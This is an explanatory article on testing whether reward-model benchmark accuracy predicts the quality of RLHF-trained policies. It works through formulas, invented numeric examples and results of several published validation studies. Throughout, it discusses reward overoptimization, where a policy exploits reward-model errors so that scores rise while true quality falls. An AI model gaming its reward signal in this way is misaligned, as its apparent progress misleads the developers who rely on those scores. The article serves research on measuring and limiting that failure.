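# How to test whether a reward model metric predicts the quality of the trained policy

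## What does it mean to validate a reward model metric?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. If it works, better answers get higher scores. Developers use these scores as a stand-in for human judgment in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for training a language model to give answers that people prefer. The language model being trained is called the policy.

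Developers often choose between several reward models by comparing them on a metric, a measurement that doesn't require training a policy. The usual metric is accuracy on a benchmark of answer pairs. But developers care about the outcome, which is the quality of the final policy. A validation study checks whether the metric predicts the outcome by taking several reward models, obtaining a policy with each, and comparing the metric scores with the quality of the policies. The first public benchmark for reward models, *RewardBench* (Allen Institute for AI, 2024), left that comparison to future work.

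### Learning from preference pairs

Training starts with people who read a prompt and two or more answers and pick the answer they like best. Each choice yields a prompt x, a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r. The standard reward model is a language model with one small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single score, r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, connects scores to choices:

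P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = e^r(x, y₁) / (e^r(x, y₁) + e^r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A score gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)) over all pairs. A pair with a gap of 2 in the right direction has a loss of 0.13, and the same gap in the wrong direction has a loss of 2.13, so training mainly corrects pairs in the wrong order.

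Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any probability. The raw scores of two reward models therefore share no common scale, so a metric for comparing them can't assume one.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. Guessing yields 50%, or 25% on benchmarks that set one good answer against three bad ones. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two scores. It also counts every mistake the same, whether the reward model has swapped two mediocre answers or put a terrible answer above an excellent one.

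### From reward model to policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) does change the policy. It is a reinforcement learning algorithm: the policy writes fresh answers during training, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is to maximise

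average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy and π_ref is a frozen reference, normally the policy as it stood before training. The KL divergence is the average, over answers that the policy writes, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they part. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for this KL penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

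The same paper introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which works from a fixed set of preference pairs. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Rafailov and colleagues turned this around to express the reward through the policy, then put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. That leaves a loss with no separate reward model in it:

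−log σ( β log [π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log [π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)] )

A reward model can still be used in DPO to build the preference pairs. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they took its highest-scoring answer to each prompt as the chosen one and an answer from a random position in its ranking as the rejected one. They then trained a separate policy on each reward model's pairs.

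All three methods search for answers with high scores, and some high scores are mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in a simulation where a large reward model played the part of the human judges. Its score, the gold reward, counted as the truth, and smaller reward models learned to imitate it. As the policy moved further towards what a small reward model scored highly, the gold reward first rose and then fell. This is overoptimization. For best-of-N, a simple curve fitted the gold reward well:

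R(d) = d(α − βd), with d = √KL

In this formula, α and β are fitted constants, unrelated to the penalty coefficient above. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and selecting beyond that point lowers true quality. The KL divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, the KL penalty acted much like early stopping and did not improve the gold reward at a given distance, although they warned that this result could depend on their training settings.

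Overoptimization differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert explains that in overoptimization, the policy scores higher even on new prompts, but the higher scores no longer reflect progress toward the goal.

### Equal accuracy, different policies

Accuracy alone may not predict the trained policy's quality, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a policy can give eight answers to a prompt, with true quality from 8 (best) to 1 (worst). Two reward models score them as follows.

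| True quality | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from A | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Score from B | 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

Eight answers, with quality from 1 (worst) to 8 (best), make 28 pairs. Reward model A orders seven answers perfectly but puts the worst one on top, so it gets 7 pairs wrong. Reward model B scores answers 2 and 3 above answers 4, 5 and 6, which makes 6 wrong pairs, and it scores answer 2 above answer 3, which makes a seventh. Both models order 21 of the 28 pairs correctly, or 75%, but they have no mistakes in common.

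Now draw N different answers at random and keep the one with the highest score. The averages are:

| N | Score of the kept answer (A or B) | True quality, using A | True quality, using B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |

The reward models perform about equally well when choosing between two answers, because pairwise accuracy tests exactly that choice. When there are eight answers, A always picks the worst and B always picks the best. The column for A also shows overoptimization on a small scale, since the score rises throughout while true quality rises a little and then falls sharply.

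The comparison reverses if the policy never writes the answer of quality 1. On the remaining seven answers, A makes no mistakes and B still makes seven. Which reward model is better therefore depends on what the policy writes and how strongly the method selects. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) also found in simulation that reward models of similar accuracy led to policies of quite different quality.

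### The quantity under study

The metric has no influence of its own on the policy. Both measurements start from the reward model and then go separate ways:

test pairs → metric ← reward model → policy → outcome

A reward model metric is computed from the model's scores on a fixed set of answers, often written by other language models. In training, the reward model scores or selects answers from one particular policy, a training method uses those scores, and someone measures the result on a different set of prompts. Any of these steps can make the metric a worse predictor of the trained policy's quality.

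For a reward model r, M(r) denotes the metric and Y(r) the outcome. A validation study estimates the association between M(r) and Y(r) across a population of reward models, for a given starting policy, set of training prompts and training method. Changing the population or any of these conditions changes the quantity being estimated. In the study by Frick and colleagues, the population was popular, general-purpose reward models with high scores on RewardBench. The starting policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and the training method was DPO. The outcome came from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. The researchers limit their result to that starting policy and method.

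The unit of analysis in such a study is the reward model. Frick and colleagues computed accuracy on 16,038 human preference pairs and collected 12,190 votes on the finished policies, but they trained policies with nine reward models, so their correlations are based on nine data points. More pairs would make each accuracy estimate more precise but would not add data points. At a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points with 10,000 pairs and 0.04 with a million.

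Reusing reward models does not solve this problem. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models and used each in turn as the gold reward for the other nine. The resulting 90 combinations all draw on the same ten reward models and ten policies, so they carry much less information than 90 independent cases would.

### Three correlation coefficients

Most validation studies report the association as a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1 in which 0 means no association of the kind it measures. Three are common, and they can give different values for the same data. Take five invented reward models, with the outcome measured as the policy's win rate against a fixed opponent:

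| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Win rate (%) | Accuracy rank | Win rate rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 65 | 54 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 70 | 52 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 75 | 51 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 80 | 63 | 5 | 5 |

Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Take each value's distance from its column average (70 for accuracy, 54 for win rate), multiply the two distances for each reward model and add up the products, which gives 115. Then divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared distances, 250 and 110:

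r = 115 / √(250 × 110) = 0.69

Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r applied to the ranks, so it measures whether the two orderings agree and ignores the distances between values. Without ties there is a shortcut that uses the difference d between the two ranks of each reward model. The differences here are 0, −2, 0, 2 and 0, and their squares add up to 8:

ρ = 1 − 6 × 8 / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.60

Kendall's τ goes through the reward models two at a time and asks whether the one with the higher accuracy also has the higher win rate. Five reward models make ten such comparisons. Seven agree, and three do not (2 with 3, 2 with 4, and 3 with 4):

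τ = (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.40

Kendall's τ has the most direct meaning for a developer. If τ is 0.40, a developer who picks between two of these reward models by accuracy picks the better one 70% of the time. τ also tends to be lower than the other two coefficients. For a single set of PPO runs, Wen and colleagues report 0.64 for Pearson, 0.61 for Spearman and 0.47 for Kendall, so a τ from one study can't be compared directly with an r from another.

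The correlation in the table depends almost entirely on reward model 5. Without it, Pearson's r drops from 0.69 to 0.08, which is why a coefficient from a handful of reward models needs a confidence interval.

### Cost and consequences

Validation studies are rare because each data point requires a new policy. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report in *RewardBench 2* that scoring about 160 reward models on their benchmark took around 30 GPU-hours in total. A single PPO run took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours, about 25 times as much, and they made 17 such runs. Best-of-N needs far less compute because the policy writes its candidate answers once and every reward model scores the same ones, so the team could test 113 reward models that way. Frick and colleagues, who also used human judges, stopped at nine reward models because of the expense of training the policies and collecting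 the votes.

Developers rely on these metrics when they download a reward model from the top of a leaderboard. Metrics also guide how people build reward models. Malik and colleagues trained about 120 small reward models with different base models, preference data and training lengths, and compared them by benchmark accuracy. They concluded, among other things, that a second pass through the data can help, contrary to common practice. If accuracy doesn't predict policy quality well, applying such lessons may raise benchmark scores without improving the trained policies.

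Researchers still disagree about how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of its policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between the two the "proxy gap", and *R-Align* (2026) reports only a weak correlation between them among reward models whose accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%. Malik and colleagues consider high accuracy necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF results. They advise developers who plan to use PPO to use the recipe behind a top-ranked reward model in their own setup, instead of downloading the model itself.

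## Which outcome should the metric predict?

Researchers who disagree about accuracy often measure different outcomes. Frick and colleagues counted votes from the public, Malik and colleagues averaged scores on task benchmarks, and Wen and colleagues graded the policies with another reward model. A policy can do well on one measure and badly on another, so a correlation is hard to interpret without knowing which outcome the researchers measured.

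### Human votes

Votes measure which of two answers people prefer when shown both side by side. Frick and colleagues put their nine trained policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, alongside three unmodified Llama models. Each model took part in about 2,000 comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry fit turned the votes into an Arena score for each model.

The nine policies scored between 1172 and 1216, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±9 points. On the Arena scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so the best policy's 44-point lead over the worst corresponds to a win rate of only 56%. Four of the policies scored between 1172 and 1176, too close together to rank. The untrained starting policy scored 1178, so it is unclear whether training with those four reward models did slight harm or had no effect.

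Votes are the most expensive of the four outcomes to collect, and every new checkpoint needs new ones. They also reflect voters' biases. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, notes that users tend to prefer long answers and that reward models can pick up the same bias. If length raises both the metric and the outcome, it accounts for part of their correlation. Frick and colleagues checked this by recomputing the Arena scores with a statistical adjustment for style. The correlations fell slightly for metrics based on human preferences and did not change for metrics based on correct answers.

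A vote doesn't record its reason, either. A fluent answer with a factual error can win if the voter doesn't check the fact.

### Averages over task benchmarks

Task benchmarks measure whether the policy's output is correct, for example whether a solution reaches the known result or a program passes its tests. They need few resources once the policy exists, so researchers can run them on every checkpoint. Malik and colleagues averaged scores on nine such tasks. Their starting policy scored 54.1, and their best PPO policy scored 60.7.

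Such an average is biased towards skills that a program can check, and mostly misses tone, tact and the quality of longer writing. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, deliberately accepted this limit and used only mathematics. Because a mathematical solution is either right or wrong, disagreement about which answer is better can't explain a weak correlation. Their results may not carry over to chat.

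Averaging can also hide effects that run in opposite directions. Suppose four reward models raise a policy's maths score by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points and its instruction-following score by 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The average gain is 2.5 points for all four. A metric that ranks them perfectly for maths ranks them in reverse order for instruction following, and it can't correlate with the average because the average doesn't vary.

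Real tasks are less extreme, but their scores don't all rise and fall together. In the best-of-N experiments of Malik and colleagues, IFEval (which tests following precise instructions) and PopQA (factual questions) correlated less with the other tasks than the other tasks did with each other. An average over such a set mainly reflects the tasks whose scores correlate. Publishing each task's result next to the average lets readers see which tasks differ from it.

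### Win rates from a model judge

A model judge is a language model that compares two answers and picks the better one, replacing human voters at a small fraction of the price. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) used one as a secondary outcome in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, where they trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. A GPT model compared answers from before and after training on 500 prompts. At a win rate near 50%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, two policies must differ by about 6 points before the difference is clear.

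Model judges, like people, tend to prefer longer answers, so many researchers use win rates that correct for length. Judges also tend to favour their own text. Malik and colleagues found a similar bias in reward models. They collected eight language models' answers to 977 prompts, and reward models ranked answers from their own base model or its close relatives higher than other reward models did. A judge from the same lineage as some of the reward models could therefore favour the policies trained with them, which would inflate those policies' measured quality.

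Providers can also retire hosted judges. Shang and colleagues lost access to the GPT-4 version they were using when its provider retired it, so they used a newer one to judge their fourth language model. Each language model had a single judge throughout, so comparisons between reward models remain fair, but comparing win rates across the language models is riskier.

### A simulated gold reward

In a simulated study, the outcome is the average gold reward of the policy's answers. Labeling these answers takes almost no human effort. For their main outcome, Shang and colleagues scored ten answers to each of 500 prompts for every policy. Wen and colleagues sampled and scored about 35 million answers for their best-of-N experiments, far more than people could read.

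A gold model is an imperfect substitute for human preferences. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the reward models under test, to imitate human preferences that are too complex for a network to capture fully. In their main experiments, Wen and colleagues used the same size, base model and training data for the gold model and the tested models, except that they deliberately flipped different shares of the labels. Such models probably share many errors. If they all overrate long answers, a policy that learns to ramble will also get a higher gold reward.

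Simulation may also make correlations too high. In both studies, the gold model supplied the outcome as well as the correct labels for the metric's test pairs. A real developer gets the labels from annotators and the outcome from users, and the two groups may want different things.

The choice of gold model affects the answers to some questions more than others. When Wen and colleagues used a gold model trained on clean labels, the gold reward hardly fell as best-of-N selection became stronger. When they used one trained on data with 15% of the labels flipped, the gold reward fell noticeably for nearly all the other reward models. A reader who saw only the first result would conclude that overoptimization was not a problem.

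Comparisons between metrics have been less sensitive to how the outcome is measured. Shang and colleagues tested several variants of accuracy and saw similar trends with a second gold model, although they ran this check on only one small language model. The GPT judge also gave similar trends. Kim and colleagues used problems with known answers, so they could compare a gold model with the truth. They correlated 16 benchmark designs with overoptimization, measured once by gold reward and once by correctness. The squared correlations from the two measures differed by at most 0.11 for one policy and by less than 0.01 for the other. This was a favourable case because they had chosen the reward model best at selecting correct solutions as their gold model. A simulated study is more convincing if it repeats its main analysis with a gold model from another lineage.

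### Policy regret and the normalised drop ratio

Gold models differ in scale, so a gain of 2 points may be large for one and trivial for another. Wen and colleagues pooled results from ten gold models and needed an outcome without units. Let J(π) be the average gold reward of the answers that policy π writes. They define policy regret as

regret(π) = (J_max − J(π)) / (J_max − J_min)

where J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest values that any policy can reach within a given KL divergence of the starting policy. The best such policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has a regret of 1.

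Nobody can compute this in practice, because it requires the best possible policy, and training runs are hard to stop at an exact KL divergence. Wen and colleagues therefore train one more policy directly on the gold reward, with the same settings, and calculate the normalised drop ratio:

NDR = (J(policy trained on proxy) − J(start)) / (J(policy trained on gold) − J(start))

The proxy is the reward model under test. Suppose the starting policy has a gold reward of 2, the gold-trained policy has 6, and the reachable values run from −3 to 7.

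| Policy | Gold reward J | NDR | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Trained on gold | 6.0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Trained on proxy 1 | 5.0 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Trained on proxy 2 | 1.0 | −0.25 | 0.60 |
| Trained on proxy 3 | 6.4 | 1.10 | 0.06 |

A high NDR is good, unlike a high regret. This is easy to get wrong because Wen and colleagues describe the NDR as an estimate of regret and a measure of deterioration, and the sentence below their formula swaps the two trained policies. When they report a positive correlation between accuracy and "policy regret", they mean that more accurate reward models lead to better policies.

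The NDR can exceed 1, as it does for proxy 3, because training on the gold reward doesn't always find the best policy. Shang and colleagues prove this for a simplified setting. If the starting policy often writes a mediocre answer and rarely writes the best one, training on the gold reward first makes the mediocre answer more common, and progress can then stall for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score prevents this, so the policy improves faster even though the error lowers the reward model's accuracy.

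The ratio also becomes unstable when gold training barely raises the gold reward. In the example, an error of 0.1 in the gold reward of a proxy-trained policy shifts its NDR by 0.025. If the gold-trained policy had reached a gold reward of only 2.2, the same error would shift the NDR by 0.5. A study with a single gold model and a single starting policy can avoid this problem by using the plain gain in gold reward, as Shang and colleagues did. For one of their language models, the gains ranged from 0.22 to 0.37 across the 13 reward models.

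### When to measure

Because of overoptimization, the outcome depends on when researchers measure it. The best-of-N curve of Gao and colleagues, R = d(α − βd) with d = √KL, is enough to show how much this matters. Here are three invented reward models whose policies follow curves of that shape up to a KL divergence of 16:

| Reward model | α | β | Gain at KL = 1 | Gain at best checkpoint | Gain at last checkpoint |
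|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 | −1.60 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 1.13 | 0.72 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

A different reward model does best in each column. C improves the policy fastest but later ruins it, while E improves it slowly without ruining it. The ranking at KL = 1 is the reverse of the final ranking, so a metric that predicts one perfectly gets every pair wrong on the other.

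Measuring policy quality at a fixed KL divergence from the initial policy lets us compare reward models after the policy has changed by the same amount. This is easy with best-of-N, where N determines the divergence, and harder with PPO. The quality of the last checkpoint is what a developer gets by training for a set time without monitoring quality, while the quality of the best checkpoint is what they could get by testing often and stopping at the right moment.

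Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint over several hyperparameter settings. This is close to what a careful laboratory would do, but it can hide a later collapse. Under this rule, C and D would look fairly similar, although C ends far below the starting policy. Choosing the maximum also inflates scores. If ten checkpoints have the same true quality and independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of them will look about 0.8 points better than it is. The inflation grows with the number of checkpoints and settings, so every reward model should get the same number of tries. Malik and colleagues, however, gave extra runs with a weaker KL penalty to the reward models descended from a different model than the policy. Those reward models still trailed the others, so the extra tries can't explain the gap.

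Frick and colleagues make a similar distinction when they evaluate reward models on best-of-N selection with up to 32 answers. One of their metrics is the highest score reached at any N, which largely leaves out overoptimization. Another is the score at 32 answers, which includes any decline after the peak. On a set of programming problems, many reward models peaked before 32 answers.

### Overoptimization as the outcome

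Kim and colleagues used the whole curve instead of a point on it. They drew 1,024 solutions to each of 500 maths problems, let each of 14 reward models select among them, and fitted two curves over d = √KL. The curve f follows the true reward of the selected solutions, and g follows the reward model's own score. Their degree of overoptimization is the area between the curves divided by the area under the true one:

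γ = ∫|f − g| / ∫f

For example, let f = d(1 − 0.3d) and g = d(1 − 0.1d), with d running from 0 to 2. The areas under them are 1.20 and 1.73, so γ = 0.53/1.20 = 0.44. A γ of 0 would mean that the reward model's score follows true quality over the whole range of d.

Measuring γ requires no training, but it does require scoring more than 500,000 solutions per reward model. It also captures less than the quality of the final policy. Across reward models, γ was closely related to the results of best-of-64 and PPO, but the benchmark designs that best predicted γ were not the best predictors of PPO results. One design had a squared correlation of about 0.9 with γ and 0.74 with PPO results, while another design's squared correlation with PPO results exceeded 0.83. Kim and colleagues conclude that researchers should use γ as a diagnostic tool and not treat it as the goal.

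### Ceilings and floors

An outcome can only distinguish reward models if the choice of reward model can affect it. In best-of-N, the size of this effect depends on the model that writes the candidate answers. If that model solves a question with probability p, random selection succeeds with probability p, and perfect selection from 16 independent answers succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^16. When all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every reward model gets the same result.

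| Chance that one answer is right | Random selection | Perfect selection | Questions on which selection can't matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 56% | 44% |
| 60% | 60% | almost 100% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 95% | almost 100% | 44% |

If 95% of a generator's answers are correct, a perfect reward model beats one that picks at random by only 5 points. Malik and colleagues had this problem when they sampled 16 answers per prompt from generators such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Too many of the answers were correct, and the scores on different tasks stopped correlating with each other. They switched to Tulu 3 8B SFT, a weaker model from an earlier stage of training, whose answers varied more in quality.

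Switching to a weaker generator made the experiment more sensitive, but it also changed what the experiment tested. A reward model that catches a weak model's crude mistakes may miss a strong model's subtle ones. A developer with a strong policy would learn more from harder prompts than from a weaker generator. Frick and colleagues filtered the prompts for their correctness metrics by difficulty, dropping most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the sampled answers were correct. The lower limit also removes cases in which a model guesses the right option after nonsensical reasoning.

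The scores of trained policies can hit a ceiling too. In the PPO runs of Malik and colleagues, nine reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69 all led to policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7. These reward models may be equally good for training. But the policy may also have had little left to gain on those nine tasks, or reporting the best checkpoint may have evened out the differences.

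### Prompts shared by metric and outcome

A metric usually looks more predictive when its test prompts resemble those used for training or for measuring the outcome. Wen and colleagues first used the same RewardBench prompts to compute the metric and to measure the outcome, then had GPT-4o rewrite a growing share of the metric's prompts. For PPO, the rank correlation between accuracy and outcome weakened steadily as the share grew. For best-of-N, the correlation was less sensitive to the rewriting.

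Subject matter also affects how well accuracy predicts the outcome. For best-of-N on maths prompts, accuracy on maths pairs had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the outcome, while the correlations for accuracy on the other four categories were between 0.24 and 0.34. With PPO, however, maths accuracy was among the worst predictors of the maths outcome. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence each other during PPO training.

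Shang and colleagues saw a larger effect. They normally computed accuracy on the training prompts, but when they used RewardBench 2 instead, accuracy's correlation with the outcome turned negative. The same gold model labelled both sets of pairs, so a change in labelling standards can't explain this. But the prompts and the answers both changed, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

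In Frick and colleagues' study, the human preference metric had an advantage over RewardBench because its data overlapped with the rest of the experiment. Of the 8,000 training prompts, 7,000 came from the same pool of 50,000 Chatbot Arena conversations as the metric's pairs, and the final votes also came from the Chatbot Arena website. RewardBench had no such connection. When the human preference metric predicts the votes better than RewardBench, some of its lead may come from this shared source of prompts and voters.

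Malik and colleagues instead drew about 70% of their benchmark from previously unpublished prompts by real users, and they checked the prompts against 20 common evaluations to rule out overlap. They were concerned about contamination. If a benchmark reuses prompts from the tasks that define the outcome, a high correlation may reflect the shared prompts rather than a general ability to judge answers.

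Whether overlap between test and training prompts is a flaw depends on how the developer plans to use the metric. A developer who will build test pairs from their own training prompts should validate the metric on such pairs, while one who will pick a reward model from a public leaderboard needs a study with separate prompts.

### Choosing the outcome in advance

With four types of outcome and three rules for choosing a checkpoint, researchers can analyze one set of reward models in 12 ways. If the metric had no predictive value and the analyses were independent, the chance that at least one would pass a 5% significance test would be 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. Real analyses overlap, which lowers that chance, but researchers who choose the outcome after seeing the results can still find a correlation where none exists.

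Researchers should decide how to measure the outcome before the first run, including the test prompts, the version of any judge or gold model, and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. The outcome should match the policy's intended use. For a maths assistant that selects from 16 answers, the natural outcome is the share of problems where the selected answer is correct, using candidates from the assistant's own model. For a chatbot trained with PPO, it is votes from people similar to its users, on the checkpoint that the developer would release under its normal stopping rule.

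## What have studies with trained policies found?

In the studies compared below, correlations between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of its policy range from below zero to 0.87, with the highest value from best-of-N selection. Correlations have been weaker and less consistent with reinforcement learning, though a study that used DPO and human voters found a fairly strong one. Two research teams have also proposed alternatives to plain accuracy, one that checks a reward model's reasons and another that ignores errors unlikely to affect training.

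Early studies found different results for PPO and best-of-N. Malik and colleagues summarise *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison and colleagues, 2024) as finding that reward models with different benchmark accuracies led to similarly good policies after PPO. In the same year, Zhou and colleagues reported a positive correlation between their benchmark, RMB, and best-of-N results. RMB uses prompts from real chatbot conversations and relies on a language model to label which answers are better.

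### Selecting answers with best-of-N

The largest sample comes from Malik and colleagues, who had 113 reward models choose among the same 16 answers to each prompt. The prompts came from seven benchmarks of maths, programming, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat. For each reward model, the team averaged the results of its chosen answers across the benchmarks. This average had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, where most questions involve picking one good answer out of four.

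Of the six parts of RewardBench 2, the one on factual errors had the highest correlation with the average score on the seven benchmarks. The maths part was an especially good predictor of results in maths and programming. Correlations were lower for the part that tests whether answers stay on topic and the part that tests whether a reward model treats equally correct answers alike. None of the seven benchmarks measures those skills directly, so the low correlations don't show that the skills are useless.

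Wen and colleagues used only ten reward models, all fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 105,000 preference pairs. They swapped a different share of the labels for each model, and models with more swapped labels were generally worse. Each model then selected from 1,280 answers to each of 2,733 prompts, which is much stronger selection than in the other experiment (a KL divergence of about 6.2 instead of 1.8).

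Accuracy on RewardBench pairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 and a Kendall correlation of 0.66 with the outcome, the normalised drop ratio. The Kendall value means that a developer who compares two of these reward models by accuracy picks the better one about 83% of the time.

Besides swapping labels, the team trained one set of reward models from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and another set on growing portions of the data. Accuracy predicted the best-of-N outcome much less well when the training data varied than when the base model did. The team also had public reward models each select from 32 answers to chat questions from MT-Bench, and GPT-4o graded the selected answers. Reward models with higher RewardBench accuracy again tended to get better grades, but models with similar accuracy got noticeably different grades.

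### Training with PPO

When Wen and colleagues used the same ten reward models for PPO, the Spearman correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.61. The Kendall correlation fell to 0.47, so the chance of picking the better of two reward models fell from 83% to 73%.

A developer usually wants the best reward model out of several, so the team also looked at how well the most accurate one did. For each gold model, they ranked the policies by outcome and divided one by the rank of the policy trained with the most accurate reward model. The average is 1 if the most accurate reward model always gives the best policy, and 0.31 if the choice among the nine candidates is random. The averages were 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, so accuracy was useful for choosing a reward model, but the most accurate one often didn't give the best policy.

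These PPO runs had no KL penalty. When the team varied the penalty, the Spearman correlation was 0.67 at β = 0.05 and 0.63 at β = 0.10. However, the most accurate reward model became less likely to produce the best policy, with the average falling from 0.52 without a penalty to 0.38 at β = 0.10. A metric can therefore rank the whole group more accurately while becoming less reliable for picking the best policy.

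In the same experiment, the Spearman correlation was 0.48 instead of 0.61 for runs without a penalty. Wen and colleagues used the same reward models in both cases and don't explain the difference, so 0.61 is a rough estimate.

Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, all starting from the policy Tulu 3 8B SFT. The results fall into three groups:

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 average | Policy average after PPO |
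|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent, and matched to the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Poor, and matched to the policy | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| From a different base model, or trained on different prompts | 5 | 65.6–72.9 | 49.2–56.4 | 54.5–58.5 |

The two outcome columns use different sets of tasks, so their levels aren't comparable. The starting policy scored 54.1 on the PPO tasks, and a policy trained with DPO on similar preference data scored 60.3.

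The benchmark did identify the poor reward models, which the team had deliberately trained on swapped labels. Training with the worst one ruined the policy. Training with another, which scored 21.9 on the benchmark, left the policy about as good as it was before.

Among the nine decent reward models, however, benchmark scores were almost no help in predicting policy quality. The best policy scored 60.7 and was trained with a reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark, while the highest-scoring of the nine reward models produced a policy that scored 59.8. Results for the same nine reward models differed by almost six points in best-of-N, but by only 1.2 points after PPO.

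The remaining five reward models had high benchmark scores and did well in best-of-N, but they trailed the decent group after PPO. Malik and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reward model and policy having different lineages. They report no correlation coefficient for PPO. Their published scores give a Pearson correlation of 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but this depends almost entirely on the worst one.

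The team also scored the 17 reward models on the original RewardBench, RM-Bench (which tests sensitivity to small errors and style) and both parts of Frick and colleagues' Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Like RewardBench 2, all of these benchmarks were related to the best-of-N results but did not reliably predict the PPO results.

### Training with DPO and asking people to vote

Frick and colleagues designed PPE to find out which measurements of a reward model best predict human votes. Its human preference part contains the 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena. Its correctness part contains answers known to be right or wrong, taken from five benchmarks covering maths, programming, general knowledge, graduate-level science and instruction following.

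The team computed several metrics for each part and correlated them with the Arena scores of nine policies, one for each reward model. Accuracy on the human preference pairs had the highest correlation, 0.77. They call this coefficient Pearson's but also describe it as comparing rankings, which would make it Spearman's.

Other metrics from the same human preference data did much worse than accuracy. A reward model can rank the 20 chatbots that wrote the answers by scoring their answers and counting how often each chatbot wins. Agreement between this ranking and the human ranking had almost no correlation with the quality of the trained policy. Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy works better because it tests individual pairs, while a ranking of chatbots averages over thousands of them. In DPO, the reward model also has to choose between individual answers, all from a single language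 model.

Accuracy on the correctness pairs predicted the votes less well. In the published scores, average accuracy over the five benchmarks has a Pearson correlation of 0.60 with the Arena score. The correlation is 0.75 for maths alone, 0.49 for general knowledge, 0.41 for programming, and below 0.2 for science questions and instruction following.

The researchers then tested whether a reward model's accuracy in its weakest category matters more than its average accuracy. They put the accuracies for categories such as hard prompts, coding and maths on a common scale, and summarised each reward model by a low, middle or high value across categories. The low values predicted the votes best, with a correlation of up to 0.80, possibly because the policy can exploit any category in which its reward model is weak.

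This idea deserves a separate test, because the researchers found the value of 0.80 by trying many summaries on the same nine reward models. Even the 0.77 comes from comparing dozens of metrics and categories, and its confidence interval is wide because there are only nine data points.

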